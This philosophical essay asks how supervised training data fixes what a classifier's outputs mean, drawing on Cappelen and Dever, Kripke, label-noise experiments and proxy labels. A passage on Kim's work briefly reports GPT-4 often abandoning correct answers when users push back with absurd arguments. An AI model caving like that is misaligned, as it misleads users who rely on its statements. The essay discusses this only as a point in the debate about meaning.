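# How training data can fix what an AI system's representations are about

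## What is it for a model's output to be about something?

Many computer programs sort people, pictures and documents into categories, and the people who use them read the results as statements, such as "this mole is malignant" or "this applicant is a bad risk." Most of these programs are made by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers agree with answers that people have already given. Nobody writes down the rule that the program follows. *Metasemantics* is the study of what makes a word or symbol mean what it does, and some philosophers of language now apply it to trained programs. They try to explain what makes an output stand for one property rather than another that usually occurs with it.

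In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage and hands over her financial history and social media accounts. The bank turns her down because a program called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550, which counts as very poor (later in the book, they simplify this output to "high risk"). Lucie asks what the output means, and the bank tells her it is an assessment of how creditworthy she is. She then asks what *makes* it mean that, and the bank struggles to answer. It can show her a diagram of the program, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and let her watch some 100,000 numbers about her go in and her score come out. She finds nothing along the way that has any obvious bearing on credit.

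Lucie might also object that the output is wrong. Suppose she pays every bill on time and always will. Then "high risk" is false of her if the output is about her risk of default. If it stood for some other property, such as living in a rented home, it could be true.

### How the program comes by its answers

SmartCredit's designers built it by *supervised training*, starting with a database of millions of old credit cases. Each case contained a person's history, written as a list of numbers, and a human assessor's verdict, called the case's *label*. The table below is a small, made-up version of the database. For simplicity, "high risk" here means having made three or more late payments in the past year.

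| Past applicant | Late payments in the past year | Home | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | rented | high risk |
| Ben | 0 | owned | low risk |
| Carl | 1 | owned | low risk |
| Dina | 3 | rented | high risk |
| Elif | 0 | owned | low risk |
| Femi | 5 | rented | high risk |

The *network* is in effect one very long formula. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on a number computed from the sum. The weights start out roughly random, so the first outputs are unreliable. Given Ana's row as the pair 4 and 1 (where 1 means renting), the network might output 0.3, which the designers read as a 30 per cent probability of "high risk". According to her label, the correct output is 1. A *scoring rule* converts the gap into a measure of error, for instance by squaring it to get 0.49. An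 *update rule* then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The designers run through the cases repeatedly until the error stops falling.

A network with enough weights could do well at this by memorising its training cases. Designers therefore keep back some labelled cases and test the trained network on them (a *held-out test*). If it does well on those too, they have some reason to trust it with new applicants.

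In this procedure, the designers supply only the labels as right answers, and no one specifies which column matters.

### Content and error

The *content* of a representation is what it is about, in the sense that makes it correct or incorrect. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can be true or false because it is about a tower and a city and represents the tower as being in the city. Cappelen and Dever's example of something without content is the left sock Alan Turing was wearing when he started his paper on computability, which is not about anything and cannot be true or false. A theory of content has to explain why something has any content at all and why it has the particular content it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers have tended to concentrate on the particular content, which is also where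 Lucie's difficulty mostly lies.

A representation *misrepresents* a case when it is wrong about that case but keeps its content. Many philosophers hold that nothing counts as a genuine representation unless it could misrepresent. For example, a state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a cloudy day.

People also use the word "mean" where error is impossible. Smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived twelve years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a girl called Colleen, whose spots can mean measles in this sense only if she has measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means that she has measles even when she is well. Lucie's complaint requires the kind of meaning that the sentence has, because if "high risk" was related to her finances only as smoke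 is to fire, she would have nothing to contradict.

### Why correlation cannot be the whole story

Causation may well be part of what gives a symbol its meaning. Thoughts of dogs, for example, may be about dogs partly because dogs cause them. But the simple theory that a symbol means whatever causes it fails, and how it fails matters for trained networks.

Suppose a mental symbol is meant to represent *horse*, but it is sometimes triggered by a cow at night as well as by horses. We would normally say that the person who sees the cow has made a mistake. But on the simple theory, a symbol means whatever causes it, so this one must mean *horse or cow at night*, and applying it to the cow is correct. Paul Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* gives the general form of the argument, using the example of a horsey-looking cow. To apply a symbol falsely is to apply it to something outside the set of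 things it is true of. If everything that can cause the symbol belongs to that set, nobody can ever apply it falsely. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory produces meanings like "horse or cow at night" where the meaning should just be "horse". The name goes back to Jerry Fodor, who pressed the difficulty in the 1980s.

One way to repair the causal theory is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, with decent light and a clear view. But this leaves open why the symbol means *horse* and not *horse in good light*. Good conditions also don't remove the other links in the causal chain. Whenever the sight of a horse triggers the symbol, an image on the retina does too, and the theory has to explain why the symbol is about the animal and not the image. Other repairs appeal to what the symbol is for, or to the way some causal links depend on others.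 None has won general agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a recurring problem is that they rely on the notion of meaning they were supposed to explain.

The same thing happens in the loan table. Everyone labeled "high risk" made three or more late payments and also rents. The two properties fit all six labels equally well, so a network that relied entirely on the housing column would get a perfect score. Testing it on held-out cases would not reveal its reliance on housing if those cases show the same pattern.

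Suppose Lucie, who rents and has made no late payments, applies and the output is "high risk". This could be a false report about her payments or a true report about her housing. We can't tell which from correlation in the training cases, because it was perfect for both properties. If we go by what triggers the output instead, it is a true report about her housing, so it no longer counts as an error, as with the cow.

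More data would help, but only up to a point. A seventh applicant who rents, pays on time and is labeled "low risk" would rule out renting as the meaning of "high risk". It would not rule out *renting and having made three or more late payments*, which fits all seven applicants, and one can always construct other candidates that fit. The problem about retinal images also arises here, because the network receives only Lucie's file and never encounters Lucie herself. If a clerk types 6 where her record has 0, we have to explain why the resulting "high risk" is a false statement about her and not a true one about the file.

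### What it means, what it responds to, what its makers wanted

People easily confuse what the output of a program like SmartCredit means with what the network responds to and what its makers wanted. In the toy case, the makers wanted to detect late payers, but the network responds to renting. Neither fact alone determines what "high risk" means.

If the meaning were whatever the network responds to, the output could never be wrong, for the reason just given. Cappelen and Dever raise a different problem for the seemingly more promising view that the makers' wishes fix the meaning. They put it to Alfred, an imaginary engineer who thinks talk of content is a waste of his time. Alfred suggests that when SkinVision, a real program that assesses photographs of moles, prints a probability of malignancy, the programmer is the speaker. Suppose a perverse programmer changes the display so that the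 same result prints as "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". On Alfred's suggestion, SkinVision would now be legal software that works very badly. Alfred finds this absurd, because the program's whole training history made it a medical detector and a change of display does not alter that. Cappelen and Dever base their own proposal on much the same idea, that training ties an output to a property.

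The distinction affects how Lucie can challenge the refusal. If the output means that she is a late payer, she can answer it with her bank statements, and the bank has made a mistake about her. If it means that she rents, her statements are irrelevant, and she should complain that the bank refused her for a bad reason. Cappelen and Dever add that the bank can owe her a justification only if there is a claim to justify.

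Engineers call it *misclassification* when a small change to a picture, perhaps too faint for the eye to notice, stops a stop-sign detector from working. As Cappelen and Dever point out, the word presupposes that the detector's output was about stop signs in the first place. Research on networks' internal activity also faces the question of what that activity is about. Researchers have found that the internal activity of different models grows more alike as the models get larger, and some infer that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similar patterns of activity cannot show why a given state represents one thing and not another. They cite work by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models have more chance correlations between their activity and any given property. When Gröger's group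 corrected for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared. Finding activity that rises and falls with some property is therefore not enough to establish what that activity is about.

Cappelen and Dever use the name No-Content-Just-Evidence for the view that we can do without content altogether. On this view, the bank could treat "high risk" as mere evidence, the way a sailor treats a falling barometer. They reply that this assumes a reliability that nobody has established. The stop-sign detector actually responds to a very complicated property of images, which they call S. In training, most of the stop-sign pictures had S and most of the others lacked it, but they think this is no good reason to expect S and stop signs to go together in new pictures.

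This seems too strong. A held-out test does provide a reason, at least for new pictures from the same source as the old ones. It provides much less for pictures of a different kind, such as doctored ones. Still, the evidence view does not help Lucie much. Its defender has to specify what "high risk" is evidence *of*, and the loan table leaves that as open as before. Cappelen and Dever do not claim to have refuted the view, but they conjecture that a satisfactory theory of such evidence would end up close to a theory of content.

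### Content without a mind, and borrowed meaning

None of this requires SmartCredit to understand what a loan is. Cappelen and Dever explicitly set aside the debate over whether a machine could really think, which they trace to the philosopher John Searle. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, likewise treat meaning as "a low bar". In one of their examples, which involves no machine, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then carries out a test at four, she has followed the message as written, although the doctor did not intend that. If words can have content that their author did not intend on that occasion, a program's output does not lack content just because the program has no intentions.

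A sceptic can accept that "high risk" has a meaning but insist that the meaning comes from people. The percent sign and the red octagon of a stop sign, for example, have meaning because people gave it to them. Searle thought the same of artefacts generally, which he called "extensions of our purposes". Stone and Stojnić accept that account for a railway sign that displays automatic service updates, because engineers designed each step from the data to the words. They reject it for chatbots, because no designer determined what a given sentence should convey. SmartCredit seems to fall between these cases, since its designers chose the words "high risk" and had a use in mind for them, but nobody chose the rule by which it applied them to Lucie.

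In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a sentence such as "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment only because a speaker intends one or the other. They argue that language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, have no such intentions. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out the sentence, a passer-by could read it as English only by pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the passer-by supplies *ersatz* meaning, and they think users supply it to chatbots' outputs as well. Against Cappelen and Dever, they object that causes are everywhere, and that an effect does not represent its cause merely by being its effect. The disjunction problem strengthens this objection against any theory that relies on causation alone.

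These sceptical positions differ on whether an output can have a correct reading. Borrowed meaning can be quite definite. A stop sign gets its meaning entirely from people, but a driver who takes it to mean "give way" has still misread it. With ersatz meaning, no reading is correct, and users do best to choose the one most likely to teach them something true. If SmartCredit's output had only ersatz meaning, Lucie could complain that the bank's staff had come to believe something false about her, but not that the output itself was false.

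We can investigate what training contributes to content by assuming only that an output like "high risk" can be correct or incorrect about an applicant, by a standard that doesn't vary from reader to reader. We don't have to decide whether the program has a mind, or whether its meaning is its own or derived from someone else's. Someone who sides with Hattiangadi and Schoubye will reject even this assumption. For them, the question is which reading of "high risk" the bank would be wise to adopt, and the facts about labels and training are relevant to that too.

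## How could a labelled training set give an output its content?

Cappelen and Dever start from a theory about names. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a student who has never heard of Peano reads on an unreliable website that someone of that name proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is false, because the proof was Gödel's. If she repeats the claim to her teacher, most of us would say that she has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a recent version of the example.

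Kripke's explanation, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), begins with a "baptism", in which somebody gives a person a name, usually by pointing at him or describing him. Those present use the name with others, who pass it on in turn. The student is at the end of a long chain of these speakers, and her word "Peano" refers to the man at its beginning. She may know almost nothing about him. Her beliefs don't determine whom she is talking about, so they can be false of him. Kripke's explanation leaves room for this sort of error, as the simple causal theory did not, because it gives the baptism a special status and allows later uses to go wrong.

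Kripke thought that words for kinds work in much the same way. People call some samples "gold", and the word then applies to whatever is the same stuff as the samples, even if nobody yet knows what that stuff is. This is closer to the SmartCredit case, since "high risk" applies to many people and a database of applicants with that label is rather like a set of samples.

But SmartCredit never points at a defaulter, describes one or decides to use a word. In a passage that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, Kripke also says that a person who learns a name must intend to keep using it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has left the chain and started a new one. SmartCredit has no intentions of either sort. Its designers do, and they chose the words it prints. Yet Cappelen and Dever insist in a later paper, *AI with Alien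 Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), that printing "Lucie is high risk" is not enough to make an output mean that she is.

### From baptism to training

Cappelen and Dever respond to this problem by abstracting from what is peculiar to human beings. They argue that Kripke's picture depends on how people happen to behave. When we judge what someone said with a name, we care more about the person at the start of the chain than about the person who best fits the speaker's beliefs. If we behaved differently, our names would get their meanings differently. Pointing and intending may therefore be only the human way of giving words their content, and something in a machine's history might give its outputs content in another way.

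A baptism ties a symbol to a thing, and the tie survives the user's later mistakes. Cappelen and Dever call this *anchoring*. In SmartCredit's case, the four steps of training might create such a tie: assessors label past applicants, the network produces outputs for the same people, the scoring rule compares the outputs with the labels, and the update rule changes the weights.

After training, the network is disposed to output "high risk" in certain cases because of its indirect contact with real applicants through the assessors. Cappelen and Dever generalise this into a principle they call AI Anchoring. Roughly, a training history of this kind can tie an output to a property, even though the system intends nothing and nobody performs a naming ceremony.

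Abstraction of this kind might seem to let anything count as meaningful. The 2024 paper addresses this worry with a character called Alex, who announces that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Told that the rock has no beliefs and belongs to no chain of speakers, Alex replies that rocks get their content in their own way, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever answer that if content consists of conditions under which something is true, then whatever fixes content must be able to account for those conditions, and the position of crystals can't. Labels are better suited to this because they sort cases into those where "high risk" is the right answer and those where it isn't, which is at least the beginning of a truth condition.

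Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that the abstraction removes something essential, the speaker's intention. They hold that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if she intends to, though the intention can be too slight for her to put into words. They are writing about language models, but their argument would apply to SmartCredit too. I think Cappelen and Dever can partly answer it. In the aardvark case, the speaker's intention settles whether a use belongs to the old chain or a new one. With a trained network, the choice of labels can settle that, so designers who retrain a network on pictures of aardvarks have started a new chain whether or not the network intends anything. This does not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more basic claim that nothing without a mind can represent anything.

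AI Anchoring covers only part of the output. For SmartCredit to say that Lucie is high risk, something must also make the output about Lucie, and something must make it a classification of her rather than a list of two items. Cappelen and Dever explain names with a theory of mental files, on which a system can denote the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. They explain the act of classifying by its purpose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the account of names. They point out that a language model has a single internal code for "Muhammad", so if a famous boxer is the main source of the information linked to that code, the model will refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

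Mścisławski (2022), reviewing the book in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, also complains that Cappelen and Dever don't justify the change of tools well enough, and don't say whether a tool they put aside has failed for good or only needs more work. The 2024 paper partly answers this complaint, though not in response to him, by suggesting that names, logical words and moral words might each get their content by a different mechanism. That would allow a mixture of tools without showing that this particular mixture is right. What follows concerns only the property that "high risk" stands for.

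### The simplest property that fits

A training history contains too much to determine by itself which property an output represents. Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not in general account for what the word refers to, drawing on work about how to explain why one thing holds *rather than* another. This goes against the view of some philosophers that "water" refers to H₂O, and not to another liquid that looks and tastes the same, because H₂O is the one that figures in the word's history. The corresponding difficulty is worse for SmartCredit, because both of the properties we want to tell apart, late payment and renting, figure in its history.

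Cappelen and Dever therefore propose, more precisely, that an output is anchored to a property P if P is the simplest property whose score against the labels is reliably low.

Properties don't normally have scores. To give P one, imagine a perfect detector of P, which outputs 1 for every case that has P and 0 for every other case, and apply the scoring rule to *its* outputs. Write P(xᵢ) for the detector's output on case i, and yᵢ for the label, with 1 for "high risk" and 0 for "low risk". If the rule squares each error and averages over n cases, then

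score(P) = (1/n) × Σ (P(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Every error here is either 0 or 1, so the score is simply the fraction of cases on which P and the label disagree. (Other scoring rules would penalise disagreement differently.)

In the six-row loan table, *having made three or more late payments* scores 0. *Having made five or more* scores 2/6 (about 0.33), because Ana and Dina have the label without the property. *Being called Ana, Dina or Femi* also scores 0, but not reliably, because its score will rise as soon as an assessor labels an applicant called George high-risk. The score has to stay low on further cases from the same source. It doesn't have to be zero, because any large database contains mistakes, and a property that matched every label would partly reflect the assessors' mistakes.

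The demand for simplicity improves on correlation by dealing with a problem that more data could not solve. *Renting* also scores 0 on the six rows, but the seventh applicant, the punctual renter labelled "low risk", raises its score to 1/7, or about 0.14. *Renting and having made three or more late payments* still scores 0, but the formula rules it out because it is more complicated than late payments alone.

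It also makes content depend on how we measure simplicity. With only the original six rows, the formula might select renting, which is a single yes-or-no entry, over late payments, which need a count and a threshold. The score also doesn't distinguish an applicant from her file. If the files are accurate, *having a file that records three or more late payments* fits the labels exactly as well as having made them. Cappelen and Dever could point out that the assessors were judging people, not files, but that is a fact about how the labels were produced, and the formula leaves it out.

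### The wolf detector

The formula, which refers to labels, a scoring rule and simplicity, also leaves out anything the network has learned.

Suppose some designers want to train a network to tell wolves from huskies. They collect 1,000 photographs and label them all correctly. Of the 500 wolves, 480 are standing in snow, and of the 500 huskies, only 20 are. The network learns to output "wolf" whenever there is snow. This rule gives the right answer for 960 of the 1,000 photographs, and the designers are satisfied. Then someone shows the network a husky in snow, and it outputs "wolf".

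On what I'll call the *labels-only reading* of the theory, the output's content is the simplest property that fits the labels, regardless of what the network has learned. Being a wolf scores 0 and being photographed in snow scores 0.04. If 0.04 is not low enough, "wolf" means wolf, and the network has misrepresented the husky. The *learned-behaviour reading* replaces the labels in the formula with the trained network's outputs. Being photographed in snow then scores 0 and being a wolf scores 0.04, so the output means something like "snow", which is true of the husky's picture.

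| Photograph | Output | Labels-only reading | Learned-behaviour reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | "wolf" | true | true |
| Husky in snow | "wolf" | false | true |
| Wolf on grass | "not wolf" | false | true |
| Husky on grass | "not wolf" | true | true |

The last column illustrates the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren say any theory of representation in machine learning must face. On the learned-behaviour reading, some outputs can still count as errors. If the network also outputs "wolf" for a few white beaches, snow may still be the simplest property that fits nearly all its outputs, and the beaches will count as mistakes. But the husky, which is the mistake the designers care about, won't. A network that relied on snow with perfect consistency would never be wrong by this standard, even if it were useless for finding wolves.

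Taken literally, Cappelen and Dever's formula is labels-only. Their discussion of the stop-sign detector supports two conflicting views of what its output is about. They say the detector really detects a complicated property, S, which suggests that its output is about S. But a doctored stop sign can fool the detector only if the output is about stop signs.

An attractive precedent for the labels-only reading is the student who can talk about Peano even though she can't tell him from Gödel. Likewise, a detector that can't tell wolves from snow might still represent wolves. The comparison is imperfect because the student would presumably accept her teacher's correction, whereas the network will keep labelling the husky a wolf until someone retrains it.

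There are two further difficulties. First, we could pair the same 1,000 labels with a network that has random weights and has learned nothing, and the formula would give its outputs the same content. The theory must therefore require that training shaped the network, and Cappelen and Dever's causal story supplies that requirement. Second, the theory must presumably also require that training had some success, but it is unclear how much is enough.

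The labels-only reading also doesn't guarantee that "wolf" means wolf. If a score of 0.04 counts as low, and snow is the simpler property, "wolf" means snow on this reading too. If every wolf had been in snow and no husky had, both properties would score 0, and "wolf" would mean whichever was simpler. A large pale area is probably easier to specify than a wolf. On this reading, calling the husky a wolf can be a mistake only if the training set itself contains enough images of wolves without snow or snow without wolves.

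### Choosing by what users can know

To choose between versions of the theory, Cappelen and Dever adapt Timothy Williamson's idea that the right way to interpret a person is the one on which she knows the most. SmartCredit may not know anything, so they count the knowledge of the *interpreter*, the people who use its outputs. On their view, we should prefer the theory of content on which those people learn the most.

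They give a similar reason for preferring Kripke's theory of human names. In the 2024 paper, they say that we use names to pass on information about distant things that we track only imperfectly, and that a causal chain suits this purpose better than the descriptions speakers have in mind. If the student's beliefs fixed whom she meant by "Peano", her one mistake would have made the name refer to Gödel. Her teacher could not then correct her by telling her more about Peano, because she would not be talking about him.

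To apply the principle to the wolf detector, suppose a park ranger uses it to look for wolves. If "wolf" means wolf, the output at least concerns what she wants to know, and on photographs like the training set it will be right 96 per cent of the time. But Williamson holds that a belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been false on a similar basis. In a park with huskies in the snow, the ranger's belief could easily have been false, so on his view it wouldn't be knowledge. If "wolf" means snow, the outputs are much more dependable, but they are no use to the ranger, because she can see the snow herself and won't learn anything about it from an output she takes to be about wolves.

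The answer seems to depend on whose interests count and what the user already understands. Mścisławski reports that the book raises the question of whether to maximise general or specific knowledge, and that what an output is about depends on the interpreter's aims. This would be a serious problem if the principle were applied case by case, because the same output from the same detector could mean "wolf" to the ranger and "snow" to a ski resort, and no common standard would make it correct or incorrect. It seems better to use the principle to choose a general theory, the one that would give users the most knowledge across many systems, and then apply that theory in every case. This would probably favour the labels-only reading, because people generally label the properties they want to know about.

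Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, applies the principle directly to outputs, citing experiments on the 2023 language model GPT-4. In one, the model often gave up a correct answer when the user challenged it with an absurd argument. In another, it stated a mathematical theory correctly but got simple applications of it badly wrong. A user who doesn't know about such weak spots could easily have been misled, so even the model's true statements don't give her knowledge. Kim concludes that, if Cappelen and Dever are right, the outputs mean nothing until researchers have found the weak spots.

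GPT-4 is out of date, but the argument could apply to any system whose users don't know when it fails, including SmartCredit. I don't think it shows that the outputs are meaningless. If no interpretation yields any knowledge, they all score zero, and a rule for picking the highest score doesn't cover ties. Still, the result counts against applying the principle to each output separately. When a bank discovers that its program does badly with, say, self-employed applicants, it learns how far to trust last week's outputs. It would be strange if the discovery also gave those outputs a meaning they had lacked.

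Cappelen and Dever begin by assuming that SmartCredit detects high risk and then build a theory on which it does. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing their book for *Philosophical Quarterly*, says its "essential premise" is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the matching human sentences. Cappelen and Dever then ask how the outputs come to have those contents. They can reasonably start from a judgement about a case, as Kripke did when he judged that the student was talking about Peano. Their method may look circular, but it would be so only if the judgement and the theory had no support except each other.

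Knowledge-maximisation could provide some independent support for the labels-only formula. We can compare what users would come to know if they read the output as being about each candidate, such as late payment or renting, without assuming in advance which is right. But the comparison depends on how well the network's actual outputs correlate with each candidate, and so on what the network has learned, which the formula ignores. For a badly trained network, knowledge-maximisation could support a different content from the one the formula gives.

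The labels may introduce a second circularity, because the assessors could sort applicants into high and low risk only because they already had the idea of high risk. The formula uses only the sorting, so it doesn't assume that the network's output has any particular meaning, but it does assume human meaning. I don't think this is a fault in a theory of how content passes from people to programs, though it would be in a theory of where all content comes from.

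Mścisławski's more general complaint is that the book never properly explains what content is or spells out its assumptions about what exists. One of his examples is its assumption that people make AI systems intentionally, whereas nobody made human beings. The 2024 paper partly answers the first part of the complaint by identifying content through what it lets us do, such as assess actions and pass on information. The assumption about human origins seems to matter less here, because anchoring needs only a training history.

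Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept something close to knowledge-maximisation, but only as advice to users. They say they are "not entirely clear" why anyone would conclude that the outputs really mean what it is useful to take them to mean. In their example, an ant leaves a trail in the sand that looks like a sentence about a bat. A passer-by might do well to believe the sentence, if it happens to be true, but the trail still isn't about a bat, so the advice alone isn't enough to give an output its content. Cappelen and Dever can agree about the ant, because nothing in the trail's history anchors it to bats. For them, the training history has to provide the content, and the knowledge principle only helps to decide which parts of that history matter.

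### Copied and retrained networks

Cappelen and Dever consider a copied network. The copy has never been trained, so on the strictest reading of the formula it has no labels and no content. That seems wrong, and Kripke's chain of transmission suggests a solution. The copy's weights come from the original, which got them from training on the labels, so the copy can inherit the original's content much as the student inherited "Peano". Nobody has to intend to preserve the meaning, because copying the file preserves the link to the labels.

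What counts as the same system is less clear. A footnote in the 2024 paper raises the question of whether two copies of a network on computers of different power are internal duplicates, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is part of it. Suppose a second bank installs a copy of SmartCredit but feeds it files with the columns in a different order. If the copy inherits its content, "high risk" still means what it meant at the first bank, and the second bank will get many false outputs. That seems a better description than saying its outputs are now true statements about something else.

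Cappelen and Dever also imagine a network that detects one species of duck, say mallards, until changes to its weights make it detect another, say teal. If its content always survived such changes, the teal detector's output would still mean "mallard" and would nearly always be wrong. Names can change what they refer to. "Madagascar" seems once to have referred to part of the African mainland, but Europeans applied it to the island by mistake, and today's speakers are not wrong to use it for the island. A good theory should likewise let an output acquire a new anchor.

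The formula can allow for retraining with new labels, but it doesn't determine which labels count. Suppose the original training set had 10,000 photographs, half of them of mallards and none of teal, and the retraining set has 1,000, with 500 teal labelled "yes" and 500 mallards labelled "no". Across all 11,000 photographs, being a mallard disagrees with 1,000 labels, a score of about 0.09, while being a teal disagrees with 5,000, a score of about 0.45. If we pool the labels, mallard therefore fits far better, even if the network now identifies teal perfectly. If we count only the latest labels, the output may come to mean "teal" near the start of retraining, when the network still responds to mallards. If an engineer changes the weights by hand, there are no new labels, so the labels-only reading can't explain a change of content.

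Their last case is a cancer detector trained on doctors' labels that starts to flag early tumours the doctors can't see. We would like to say that it has found cancers the doctors missed, rather than that it has made mistakes about what doctors call cancer. The formula can give this result if having cancer is a simpler property than looking cancerous to a certain group of doctors, and if the doctors missed so few tumours that having cancer still scores well against their labels. It might not score well enough if they missed a third of the tumours.

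## Which property do the labels fix when they are wrong or stand in for something else?

The wolf photographs all had correct labels, but real databases contain mistakes, and some databases record one property when the designers care about another. Cappelen and Dever raise the problem with two stories about Pat, a programmer putting together SmartCredit's training set. In these stories, a high-risk borrower is one who defaults.

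In one story, Pat goes through old bank records and labels the people who defaulted "high risk" and the others "low risk". Among thousands of cases, she mislabels three: A, B and C are marked "high risk" although they all repaid their loans. In the other story, the bank doesn't have enough records, so Pat makes up some extra borrowers. She writes a plausible file for each and labels it according to whether she thinks such a person would default.

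### What the cases share and what Pat meant

Cappelen and Dever consider two things that "high risk" could stand for after this training. It could be the property that all the cases with that label in fact share, or the property that Pat meant to indicate.

The *shared-property* answer handles A, B and C badly. They didn't default, so the property shared by everyone labelled "high risk" is *having defaulted or being A, B or C*. Pat's slip becomes part of what "high risk" means, and the output is true of C, who repaid in full. This is the disjunction problem again, because on this answer no one in the training set can be labelled "high risk" by mistake.

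The shared property is harder to identify for the invented borrowers, because they don't exist and so can't default. Cappelen and Dever suggest *being someone who Pat thinks would be high risk*. The invented borrowers share that property, and so do the real defaulters if Pat believes her records.

The *intended-property* answer is simpler in both stories. "High risk" means high risk because that is what Pat meant by it. The labels on A, B and C are errors. We can still ask whether real people with files like an invented one usually default, even though the invented file can't be right or wrong about an actual person.

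But suppose Pat copies her labels from the wrong database column, which records whether the borrower rents. She still means high risk, so on this answer the output does too, although every label follows renting and the network has had no contact with defaults. Training would then add nothing to the content that Pat couldn't have added by announcing what she wanted. Cappelen and Dever reject a similar view, that the makers' wishes fix the meaning.

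The simplest-property formula handles the three slips better than either answer does. With 10,000 borrowers, *high risk* disagrees with three labels, so it scores 0.0003. *High risk or being A, B or C* scores 0, but it takes longer to specify (how much longer depends on the measure of simplicity) and does no better on new borrowers. So the formula selects *high risk* without referring to what Pat had in mind.

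This assumes that we score each property against the labels Pat wrote down. Cappelen and Dever write that we compare it with "the hand-coded Q facts", where Q is the property the training set was hand-coded for. If those are the facts Pat was trying to record, we have to know what she was coding for before we can use the formula, and that was the question in both stories.

### Random and systematic mistakes

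The formula copes with A, B and C because they have nothing in common except Pat's carelessness. We can work out how far this extends. Suppose a careless assessor gives the wrong label to a fraction *e* of applicants, entirely at random, and consider a property P that differs from *high risk* on a fraction *d* of them. Where the two properties agree, P conflicts with the label whenever the label is wrong. Where they differ, P conflicts with the label whenever the label is right. On average, then,

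score(P) = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d = e + (1 − 2e)d

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the score is lowest when d is 0, meaning that P is *high risk* itself. A property defined by listing the assessor's mistakes could score lower, but not reliably.

Suppose the assessors are prejudiced instead of careless, and label every self-employed applicant "high risk". If a tenth of all applicants are self-employed people who will repay, a tenth of the labels are wrong. *High risk* scores 0.10, as it would if a tenth of the labels were wrong at random. But *high risk or self-employed* scores 0, whereas it would score 0.18 if the mistakes were random. That property is also fairly simple, and its score will stay low for as long as the same assessors do the labelling. A held-out test would support it too, because the held-out labels come from the same people.

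The formula will therefore select *high risk or self-employed*, unless 0.10 counts as low enough. In that case it may select *high risk*, which is simpler. Cappelen and Dever don't say where the threshold lies, and when the mistakes are systematic, which property the formula selects can depend on it.

The results of experiments with random mistakes match the arithmetic. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues started with correctly labelled pictures and added many more with random labels. They trained networks on the mixture and tested them on correctly labelled pictures. The table gives the results for the noisiest mixtures. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs.

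| Pictures | Random labels per correct label | Share of labels that were wrong | Accuracy on the correct test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | about 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | about 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | about 83% | 70% (right answer among the top five guesses) |

The MNIST networks can learn from mostly random labels because the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. Of every 101 labels on pictures of a four, about eleven are "4" and about ten are each of the other digits. The wrong labels pull the weights in nine different directions and largely cancel out, which leaves a weak pull towards "4". The networks need more data to learn from this weak pull. With ten random labels for each correct one, they needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and with fifty they needed 10,000.

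In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others, for example by favouring the digit that a network most often confuses with the correct digit. Accuracy hardly fell until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

But in all these experiments, the wrong label depended at most on which digit was in the picture, not on anything else about the picture. Labelling every four with a closed top as a nine would be a mistake of the same kind as the assessors' prejudice, and a network could learn it as a rule about closed tops. So the experiments support the formula's treatment of Pat's slips, but they don't show that networks avoid learning prejudice from their labels.

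There is some evidence of a similar contrast in language models. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models can learn from reasoning with many isolated errors, such as miscalculations, but that even a few errors harm training if they corrupt all the later steps. Wrong labels can still harm language models, however. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that Li and Sen compared several kinds of noise in three families of language models and found that wrong labels did more damage than bad grammar or typing errors.

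### When the label records something else

A label can also be accurate but record the wrong property. Designers often can't observe the property they want a program to detect, so they train it on a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that usually goes with that property.

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many choose the patients using commercial software that gives each person a risk score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such tool at a hospital. Patients there in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically, and the software referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

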